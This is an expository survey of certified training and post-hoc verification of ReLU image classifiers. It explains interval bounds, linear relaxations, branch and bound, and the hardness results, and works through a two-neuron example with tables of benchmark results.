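# Certified training and post-hoc verification of neural networks

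## What it means to verify a network, and why simple bounds fail on most networks

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, not just the tested ones. Researchers have studied verification most for image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The usual requirement is robustness, which means that the label should stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. Ordinary networks often fail this requirement. A small, carefully chosen change that is hard for a person to notice can make a network return a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

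There are two ways to obtain a classifier with proved robustness. Certified training trains the network so that a fast, crude proof method succeeds on it, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Post-hoc verification applies stronger, slower proof methods to a network that has already been trained. The best results now come from combining the two. Both approaches use the same definitions and face the same obstacle, which appears even in a network with two neurons.

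### Robustness as a positive margin

Most of this work concerns ReLU classifiers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each resulting number, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. In any region of inputs where the input to each ReLU keeps the same sign, the scores are linear functions of the pixels.

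The permitted changes form a ball around the original image x₀. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. (The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest single difference, so this "ball" is really a box.) On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on the common scale of 256 brightness levels. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so even at the smaller radius, and counting whole steps only, the ball can contain 5³⁰⁷² images, far too many to test them all.

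Write fₜ(x) for the score of the true class and fᵣ(x) for the score of a rival. The margin is fₜ(x) − fᵣ(x), and the network is robust at x₀ if the smallest margin over the ball is positive against every rival:

min { fₜ(x) − fᵣ(x) : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε } > 0, for every r ≠ t.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, states the problem in this form. Verification requires only the sign of the minimum, not its exact value. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that one can append a final layer that computes the margin, and then decide whether this single output stays above zero on the whole ball.

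### Attacks bound the truth from above, proofs from below

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share for which it classifies every point in the ball around the image correctly. For most networks nobody can compute true robust accuracy, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

Attack accuracy, the share of test images that a given attack fails to get misclassified, is an upper bound on the share for which the network is robust. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball, moves step by step in the direction that increases the network's error, and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the ball. If PGD succeeds, the network is not robust on that image, but an adversarial example may still exist if it fails. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound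 Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a handwritten eight. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1 found only images that the network still classified as an eight, but exhaustive search found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

Attack accuracy can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" classified about 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the attack to the defence by building adversarial examples on a copy without the component that scrambled the gradients and averaging over the defence's random noise. This reduced accuracy to 11% on a sample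 of 100 images. Attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the permitted radius, and an earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger.

Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on the share that are both correctly classified and robust if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true one. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a property or finds a counterexample, while an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Under a time limit, complete verifiers sometimes return "unknown" too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the field's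 annual contest, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns ten points whether the property holds or not, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The penalty is large because a certificate is worth little if the tool that issued it is sometimes wrong.

For many networks the two bounds are far apart. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD-altered images at radius 2/255. Its clean accuracy was 88.67% and its attack accuracy 72.41%, but its verified accuracy was about zero. They stopped verification after a leading complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Ten images are a small sample, but the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anything up to 72%.

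### Why exact verification is hard

A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, and unstable if its input may take either sign. A stable neuron acts as a linear function. Fixing the sign of each unstable neuron's input therefore leaves a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, but n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first argument that no general shortcut exists, stating that the verification problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an algorithm for them that stays fast as the problem grows. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the proof. The hardness proof translates a logic problem into a network. Given a list of conditions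 such as "A or B or not C", it builds a network that reaches a certain output exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The inputs can be any real numbers but must behave like the truth values 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange enforce this with a small sub-network that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also prove that the problem stays hard for a network with one layer and one output.

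Strictly speaking, "NP-hard" describes the search for a counterexample, and the complementary problem of proving that none exists is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this coNP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains an open region.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that listing all the linear pieces of a network is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture about how long logic problems of the above kind take to solve. The number of pieces can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers, at most n neurons per layer and d inputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding small random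 noise to every weight does not remove the worst-case difficulty, so the difficulty does not depend on delicately tuned weights. Approximate verification is also hard in general. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify any fixed fraction of the radius that an exact one would.

These results all concern worst cases. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify, and complete verifiers do settle many practical instances. But the results rule out a method that is both fast and exact on every network. Every verifier must therefore sacrifice speed or exactness on some networks, and the fast ones accept looser bounds.

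### One true property and three attempts to prove it

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. This is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. Suppose that the margin of the true class over its only rival is

y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the corner (1, 1) the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 0 = 0.5. No other point has a smaller margin, as the case analysis below proves, so the network is robust. We write a and b for the outputs of the two ReLUs.

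The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a sum, it adds the lower limits and adds the upper limits. For a difference, it subtracts the opposite limits. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends. Here that gives

x₁ + x₂ ∈ [−2, 2] and x₁ − x₂ ∈ [−2, 2],

a ∈ [0, 2] and b ∈ [0, 2],

y ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

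The lower bound is valid but negative, so the method proves nothing.

A linear relaxation works harder. It replaces each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that contain it. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output v satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines enclose a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU, hence the name triangle relaxation. When l and u are exact, it is the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU. Bunel and colleagues credit its use in verification to Ehlers. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is v ≤ z/2 + 1, so

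a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1,

a + b ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

y ≥ 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

This is closer, but it still doesn't prove the property. No other way of combining the same inequalities can prove it either, because the values x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, a = b = 1.5 satisfy all of them and give exactly −0.5.

Branch and bound gets there by splitting the problem into cases, usually by the sign of an unstable neuron's input, and bounding each case separately. Start with the sign of x₁ + x₂. If it is negative or zero, then a = 0, and since b is at most 2, y ≥ 0.5. That case is finished. If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, then a = x₁ + x₂ exactly, and with the triangle for b,

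y ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5.

The bound has not improved in this half, so we split it again by the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, y = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5. Where x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, b = 0 and y = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5. Every case now has a positive lower bound, and the smallest, 0.5, is the true minimum.

The search needed three final cases instead of the four possible sign patterns because one branch closed early. With hundreds of unstable neurons, whether a search finishes depends on such early closures. The framework of Bunel and colleagues does not specify which case to examine next, how to split it or how to bound it, and much of the progress since has come from better ways of doing these three things. The search also looks for counterexamples, since any concrete input with a negative margin ends it. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines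 branch and bound with linear bounds that it computes quickly on graphics processors.

### Where the looseness comes from

The interval bound is so poor because it treats a and b as unrelated. Neuron a reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and b only at (1, −1), so they cannot both reach 2 on the same input. Interval arithmetic keeps only each neuron's range and ignores that both depend on x₂, so it subtracts both worst cases at once.

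The triangle relaxation bounds both neurons in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels when the two inequalities are added. Its remaining error comes from the unstable neurons. At the point (1, 0), each ReLU receives 1 and returns 1, but the triangle allows it to return 1.5. These two errors of 0.5 account for the whole gap between 0.5 and −0.5. Tighter relaxations exist. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) contrasts the single-neuron triangle with relaxations that treat several neurons jointly. Semidefinite relaxations track products between neurons, but they require much more computation.

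A larger radius makes matters worse. Let the two inputs range over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], and the same calculations give:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2.5 − 4ε | ε < 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation | 2.5 − 3ε | ε < 0.83 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 2.5 − 2ε | ε < 1.25 |

The exact method certifies a radius 1.5 times that of the triangle relaxation. Li and colleagues report that the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5 on real networks.

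A larger ball also makes more neurons unstable. If the centre of the example is moved to (0.5, 0), both ReLUs receive 0.5 there. Up to ε = 0.25, neither input can change sign, so both neurons are stable and the triangle relaxation is exact. Beyond that radius, both neurons become unstable and the relaxation error appears. Interval bounds are loose even below that radius, giving 1.5 − 4ε against a true minimum of 1.5 − 2ε, because they ignore the correlation between the two neurons' inputs.

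The error grows with depth. In the original example, the margin really ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, but its computed interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5, twice as wide after a single hidden layer. A further layer would start from that wider interval. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) analysed this growth in *Certified Training*. A linear layer multiplies the half-width of an interval by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which they found to be between 10 and 100 for most layers. ReLU layers shrink the intervals, but not enough to offset this growth in networks without special training, so the width grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also prove that when neuron inputs are more often negative than positive, as they observed in trained networks, the average width after a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the width before it. The two effects reinforce each other,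 because wider intervals leave more of the later neurons unstable.

### Changing the network or changing the verifier

How severe these problems are depends on how the network was trained. Standard training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on unaltered images. That objective does not cover the rest of the ball around each image, so a network can fit its training images well while its margin turns negative a tiny distance away. With standard training, Mao and colleagues reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the architecture found in most certified-training papers.

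Adversarial training aims to train a network on the worst-case input in the ball around each image instead of on the image itself. Finding that input is as hard as exact verification, so the procedure runs an attack, usually PGD, on each training image and trains on the result. The resulting networks resist attacks well but are still hard to verify. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) notes that the share of images with a proof usually stays low whichever relaxation is used. Müller and colleagues measured one likely reason on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In an adversarially trained network, 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable on average, against 1.18% in a network trained with interval bounds. They used interval bounds to decide which neurons counted as unstable, so part of the 65.5% reflects the looseness of the intervals.

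Certified training minimises a loss computed from provable bounds on the network's outputs. It therefore over-approximates the worst-case error, whereas adversarial training under-approximates it (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Minimising this loss leads to weights for which the bounds are tight. In the tests of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, a network trained with interval bounds had a verified accuracy of 55.99% and an attack accuracy of 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage points. Its clean accuracy was 67.49%, about 21 percentage points lower than that of the adversarially trained network.

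The two-neuron example allows the same choice between changing the network and changing the verifier. We could change the network so that its margin is 2.5 − 2 ReLU(x₁), which has the same minimum of 0.5 on the square. Interval bounds prove this immediately, since ReLU(x₁) lies between 0 and 1. But the new margin doesn't depend on x₂, so any information x₂ carried about the class is lost. Keeping the network and changing the verifier avoids this loss, but it required checking three cases here and may require up to 2ⁿ in a network with n unstable neurons.

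## The case for training networks so that simple bounds succeed

The hardness results for exact verification apply to worst-case networks, and supporters of certified training argue that nobody has to use those networks. Many different settings of the weights fit the same training images, and some of the resulting networks are much easier to verify than others. Developers can therefore train for a network whose robustness takes little computation to prove.

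Wong and Kolter (2017) observe in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that researchers kept proposing defences that held only until somebody designed a better attack. Attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the review period ended. Wong and Kolter call this situation "untenable" for systems in which a single error can have very serious consequences. Exact solvers would end this cycle, but they thought it prohibitively difficult to scale such solvers even to medium-sized networks. Exact solvers are also too slow to run at every step of training. A relaxation is fast enough for that, and the weights can then adapt to it, so a bound that is useless on an arbitrary network may be nearly exact on a network trained with it.

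### Replacing the worst case with an upper bound

Robust training starts from a min-max problem. Write θ for the weights of the network f and L for the loss, a number that is small when the true class y scores well above its rivals. The aim is to find

min over θ of the average over training pairs (x, y) of max { L(f(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful permitted change δ, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound.

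The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes this easy. It depends only on the differences between scores, and it rises whenever the margin over any rival falls. Suppose that for each rival class i we have a proved lower bound mᵢ on the margin over the whole ball. We can then compute the loss as if every margin sat at its lower bound at once, giving the true class a score of 0 and each rival a score of −mᵢ. No point in the ball can have a larger loss:

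max { L(f(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } ≤ L(−m, y).

Wong and Kolter proved this inequality for their bounds, and later methods kept it. Kaulen and colleagues call the right-hand side the verified loss. With two classes, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is large when m is negative and close to zero when m is large and positive.

Lowering the verified loss also lowers the true worst-case loss. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversarial training lacks this property. It minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the worst-case loss may stay high.

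Training can use any sound method of computing m that works with gradient descent. A low verified loss on the training images proves nothing about a new image, so a user has to compute the bounds again for each one.

### Intervals through a layer

Gowal and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, compute m with interval bounds. They describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. For a layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b, the new centre and radius are

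μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The radius can only add up, because absolute values leave nothing to cancel. For the ReLU that follows, the method goes back to the two ends of the interval, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′, and applies the ReLU to each. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications, so bounding the whole network takes about as long as running it twice.

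The two-neuron network has margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLU inputs have centre 0 and radius 2, and both outputs have centre 1 and radius 1. The margin then has centre 0.5 and radius 2, so its lower limit is again −1.5.

Gowal and colleagues use the output intervals to construct what they call worst-case logits (class scores), in which the true class gets the lowest score its interval allows and every other class gets the highest. Applying the cross-entropy to these logits gives a verified loss.

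Bounding the scores separately loses some precision, because the same neurons often feed several of them. Suppose the two-neuron network computed its margin from a true-class score of 2.5 + a and a rival score of 2a + b, where a and b are the two ReLU outputs. Separate bounds would put the true-class score at no less than 2.5 and the rival score at no more than 6, so the margin would be at least −3.5. Subtracting first gives 2.5 − a − b, and the bound returns to −1.5. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last layer with the subtraction. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For their smallest network at radius 0.4, merging lowered the verified error by 3.88 percentage points under one choice of loss, and by less for larger networks.

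### What training does to the two-neuron network

At the origin, the two-neuron network has a margin of 2.5, which gives a clean loss of 0.08. Its interval bound of −1.5 gives a verified loss of 1.70, even though the network is robust on the square. Gradient descent on the verified loss will change the weights to raise the bound.

Halving the weights inside both ReLUs is one such change. The margin becomes

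y = 2.5 − ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2).

Each ReLU input now lies in [−1, 1] and each output in [0, 1], so y ≥ 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The interval proof succeeds. The verified loss falls to 0.47, and the clean loss at the origin remains 0.08.

The network also responds half as strongly to its input. Its true margin on the square now ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 instead of 0.5 to 2.5, and the computed interval is still twice as wide as the true range. The weaker response can cause errors on other images. Suppose an image of the rival class lies at (2, 0), outside the square. The original network has a margin of −1.5 there and classifies the image correctly, but the halved network has a margin of +0.5 and gets it wrong.

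Adjusting the constant does not help. If the constant is c and we multiply the weights inside the ReLUs by a positive number s, the interval bound on the square and the margin at (2, 0) are both c − 4s. This value has to be positive for the proof to succeed, but negative for the network to label (2, 0) correctly. The true minimum on the square is c − 2s, so every network with c between 2s and 4s is robust on the square and correct at (2, 0), but interval bounds can verify none of them.

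A differently built network avoids this conflict. Its margin, 2.5 − 2 ReLU(x₁), equals −1.5 at (2, 0), and interval bounds can verify it on the square. But it misclassifies other inputs, such as a rival image at (0, 3), where its margin is 2.5 and the original network's is −0.5. With millions of weights, training has far more such alternatives to search. The case for certified training depends on whether a good one exists and whether gradient descent can find it.

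### Raising the radius gradually

Training usually fails if it starts at the full radius. Interval bounds on a network with random weights are extremely wide, so the verified loss is huge, and the quickest way to reduce it may be to ignore the input. Gowal and colleagues found that none of their MNIST networks trained successfully at radius 0.4 without a gradual increase in ε. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as predicting "one" for every digit.

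Their remedy is a schedule for two quantities. The loss is a weighted sum,

κ × (clean loss) + (1 − κ) × (verified loss at radius ε).

Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. κ then gradually falls to a final value of 1/2 or 0 while ε rises to its target, so at each stage the network only has to tighten its bounds for a slightly larger ball than before. On CIFAR-10, the schedule had 5,000 steps of ordinary training, 50,000 steps of gradual change and 45,000 steps at the final settings. The final training radius was 10% larger than the test radius because the team found that training with a larger radius generalizes better to new images.

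The final value of κ also controls the trade-off between clean and verified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with κ falling from 1 to 1/2 and got a clean accuracy of 54.53% and a verified accuracy of 30.45%. Keeping κ at 0 throughout the increase in ε raised verified accuracy by less than three points, to 33.06%, but lowered clean accuracy by more than eight, to 45.98%.

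### From linear relaxations to intervals and partly back

The early papers report error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy. Wong and Kolter trained with linear relaxations. Under the triangle relaxation, the smallest margin over the ball is the solution of a linear programme, but solving one for every image and every rival class would take far too long. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, and any permissible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound, though not necessarily the best one. Wong and Kolter showed how to compute such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

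On the two-neuron network, the backward pass replaces each ReLU output in the margin with its upper line and again gives the triangle bound of −0.5. Finding the lower and upper limits of the hidden neurons takes the most computation, since it requires an extra pass for every unstable neuron.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, this training produced a network with 98.20% clean accuracy and 94.18% verified accuracy. An ordinary network of the same design had 98.93% clean accuracy, but PGD cut that to 18.32%, and the same bounds could not certify it on any image. The only comparable guarantee, from a semidefinite method for two-layer networks, was 65%. Wong and Kolter described their network as by far the largest provably verified one they knew of, and the result showed that a deep network could be trained to be provably robust. Training took five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and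 a thousand times as long as ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, it also reduced clean accuracy from 90.64% to 78.27%.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, arrived at a similar idea from program analysis. Abstract interpretation checks software by computing with sets of possible values instead of single values. Their system, DiffAI, passes such sets through a network in a form that gradient descent can use. The sets range from simple boxes, which amount to interval bounds, to more precise but slower shapes. In their conference abstract, they presented DiffAI as a way to train large networks that were both certifiably more robust and more accurate. Zhang and colleagues quote 62.0% clean and 52.2% verified accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a figure that their own method soon passed.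 *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier.

DeepMind researchers first tried a more elaborate approach. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together, one to classify images and the other to compute bounds for the classifier. They believed this was the first method to produce verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10. Gowal and an overlapping team then dropped the second network and found that plain interval bounds worked better.

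This result surprised both the field and the team behind it. On MNIST at radius 0.3, verified accuracy rose from the 80.68% of earlier work to 91.95%. Gowal and colleagues also compared interval bounds with an exact solver that had up to ten minutes per image and fell back on a linear relaxation if time ran out. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval bounds verified 31.56% of the test images and the much slower procedure verified 32.04%. At 2/255 the gap was larger, 44.12% against 50.02%, and a previously published linear-relaxation network still did better, with 53.89%. They concluded that tight verified bounds did not require tight relaxations, because the network adapts during training until the loose ones become accurate.

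The speed of interval training contributed to the result. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training set took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with intervals, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. With the time saved, the team could train larger networks and tune them more carefully. They could also train the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, that network had a verified accuracy of 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for ordinary training.

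The headline figure at 8/255 somewhat overstates the method's performance. Zhang and colleagues learned from the DeepMind team that reaching that figure had required an additional loss on images altered by PGD. Without that loss, interval bounds verified only 26.48% of the test images.

Zhang and colleagues agreed that interval bounds were right for the end of training, but argued that their looseness at the start made training unstable. Their method, CROWN-IBP, bounds every hidden neuron with intervals, then makes one backward pass with a linear relaxation called CROWN to bound the final margins. Applying CROWN to every hidden neuron would take roughly one forward pass per neuron. A single backward pass from the output multiplies the computation only by the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. During the ramp-up, the method gradually shifts from the CROWN-style bound to the pure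 interval bound.

The gain was largest at the small radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept the tighter bound to the end of training, verified accuracy was 53.97%, compared with 44.12% for the interval bounds of Gowal and colleagues. They also reported the first guarantees at 16/255. The paper seemed to show that tighter bounds were useful after all, at least early in training.

A network trained to be easy to verify may be easy only for the proof method it was trained with. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a small MNIST network trained with interval bounds at radius 0.3. Interval bounds verified 89.32% of the test images, CROWN 34.74%, and Wong and Kolter's bounds 2.23%, although both linear methods are usually much tighter than intervals. One reason is that the linear methods keep only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, and that line can allow negative outputs, which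 the interval rules out. An exact solver doesn't have this problem, since it can prove anything that intervals can.

### Shorter training from better starting weights

By 2020 the leading recipes needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and the gradual increase in ε could take up about half of them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced this to the starting weights. With random weights symmetric around zero, a ReLU halves the average width of the intervals, and a layer with n inputs multiplies it by n times the average absolute weight. The combined growth factor per layer is therefore

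(n/2) × average |W|.

Standard ways of choosing the starting weights keep ordinary signals at a steady size from layer to layer, but they don't do the same for the widths of intervals. One of the most common multiplies the width by √n/4 in a layer with n inputs, which is about 45 when n is 32,768. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

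Shi and colleagues also found that interval training pushes neurons towards a dead state, in which their input is negative throughout the ball and their output is always zero. A dead neuron's interval has no width, but too many dead neurons leave the network with little capacity to tell images apart. To counter this, they used batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values in each layer, and added two penalties during the ramp-up, one on wide intervals and one on an imbalance between active and dead neurons.

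These changes cut the schedule to 160 passes and about 2.6 hours on a single graphics processor. Shi and colleagues estimate that an earlier CROWN-IBP recipe with 2,000 passes took about 20 times as long in total. At 8/255, verified accuracy averaged 34.42% over five runs, compared with 30.57% for interval training on the same schedule without the changes. Batch normalisation in every layer raised verified accuracy to 32.99%, which was more than half of the gain. Adding only the new starting weights to that lowered accuracy slightly, and they helped only when combined with the penalties. This suggests that the exploding intervals at the start were a problem in this network but not the main one, although Shi and colleagues report that the new weights matter more in deeper networks.

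The paper was taken as evidence that intervals alone, with proper preparation, could match or beat CROWN-IBP. The progress at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 over these years looks like this, with the 2018 linear-relaxation result coming from a follow-up to Wong and Kolter's paper:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation, 2018 follow-up | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| DiffAI follow-up, Mirman and colleagues | 40.2% | 23.2% |
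| Intervals with an added PGD loss, Gowal and colleagues | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| Intervals with short warm-up, Shi and colleagues, best run | 48.94% | 34.97% |

Later work has surpassed all of these results. Mao and colleagues reached 35.28% at 8/255 by retuning plain interval training, and losses that mix in adversarial examples have since improved the results further, mostly at the smaller radius. But the leading methods still compute their bounds with intervals and use the starting weights and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

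### Cheap checks and unknown attacks

One practical advantage that supporters claim, besides the certificate itself, is that checking an image takes about as much computation as running the network on it twice. Exact solvers can take minutes per image, and Gowal and colleagues could not use one on their ImageNet network. A check this fast can run while the system is in use, and Wong and Kolter showed that it does not require the correct label. If the bounds prove that every image within ε of an input receives the same label as the input, then the input cannot be a successful attack on a correctly classified original within that distance, because the original would receive that label too. A system could accept such inputs and flag the rest for a person to examine.

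Such a filter never misses an attack within the radius, but it raises many false alarms. In the best run of Shi and colleagues, the network classified 48.94% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, and robustness could be proved for 34.97%, so the filter would flag more than a quarter of the photographs that the network gets right. It would also accept some wrong answers, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every input within the radius.

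The second advantage is that the guarantee does not depend on which attacks researchers know about. It covers every change within the radius, including those that no current method can find, and it holds even against an attacker who knows all the weights. Accuracy measured under attack can fall when somebody improves the attack, while verified accuracy can only rise as verifiers improve. However, the guarantee does not cover changes outside the radius. Wong and Kolter point to specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software and to simple rotations that fooled image classifiers. Both change some pixels by far more than any radius for which these networks have proofs.

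## The case for verifying networks as they were trained

Certified training changes a network to make its robustness easier to prove. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) argue for improving the verifier instead, so that it works on "verification-agnostic" networks, which are trained without any steps to make verification easier. They built such a verifier, SDP-FO, and later researchers adopted the networks they tested it on as a standard benchmark.

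### Why leave training alone

Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons for verifying networks as they were trained. One is that developers could use whatever training method gives the best network, without having to make the network suit a verifier. With a strong enough verifier, they could, for example, keep adversarially trained networks and their higher clean accuracy.

Companies train large production models in highly specialised pipelines that are hard to modify. A post-hoc verifier needs only the finished network, so companies can use one without changing the pipeline.

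The remaining reason is that people want to prove that classifiers tolerate changes nobody has a formula for, such as changes in lighting or in a person's skin tone. A limit on the change to each pixel doesn't describe such changes, so researchers learn them from data. They train a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, so that small changes to the code produce realistic changes to the image. Wong and Kolter, who had earlier pioneered certified training, developed a general method of this kind in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) and applied it to lighting, among other things. To prove that a classifier tolerates every lighting change in the learned set, a verifier must analyze both the generative network and the classifier, and certified training of the classifier doesn't make the generative network easier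 to verify.

The two approaches had researchers in common. Four of the authors (Dvijotham, Uesato, Bunel and Kohli) had also worked on DeepMind's 2018 paper on interval training. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), presented testing, robust training and formal proof as parts of one programme, and named learned specifications as a future goal. The interval-training work had also shown that better verifiers were needed. When Gowal and colleagues ran their exact solver on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, it produced only trivial bounds within the time limit.

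### The limit of linear relaxations

By 2019 there were many fast verifiers based on linear relaxations. They gave poor results on networks without certified training, but it was unclear whether the cause was the relaxation itself or the shortcuts that made the verifiers fast. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried to determine which it was.

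Salman and colleagues first showed that these verifiers all belong to one family. Each replaces every ReLU with convex constraints on that neuron alone. None can give a better bound than a linear programme that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron and computes the neuron's lower and upper limits by solving further linear programmes of the same kind. Some verifiers work with the dual problem instead, but Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound has the same value.

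They then computed this best possible bound, which no practical verifier does. For each image, this requires solving two linear programmes for each hidden neuron and one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they also ran PGD, the fast bounds of Wong and Kolter, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The table gives MNIST results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with error rates converted to accuracies.

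| Training | Radius | Clean | Attack | Exact solver | Best linear relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified, with linear relaxations | 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

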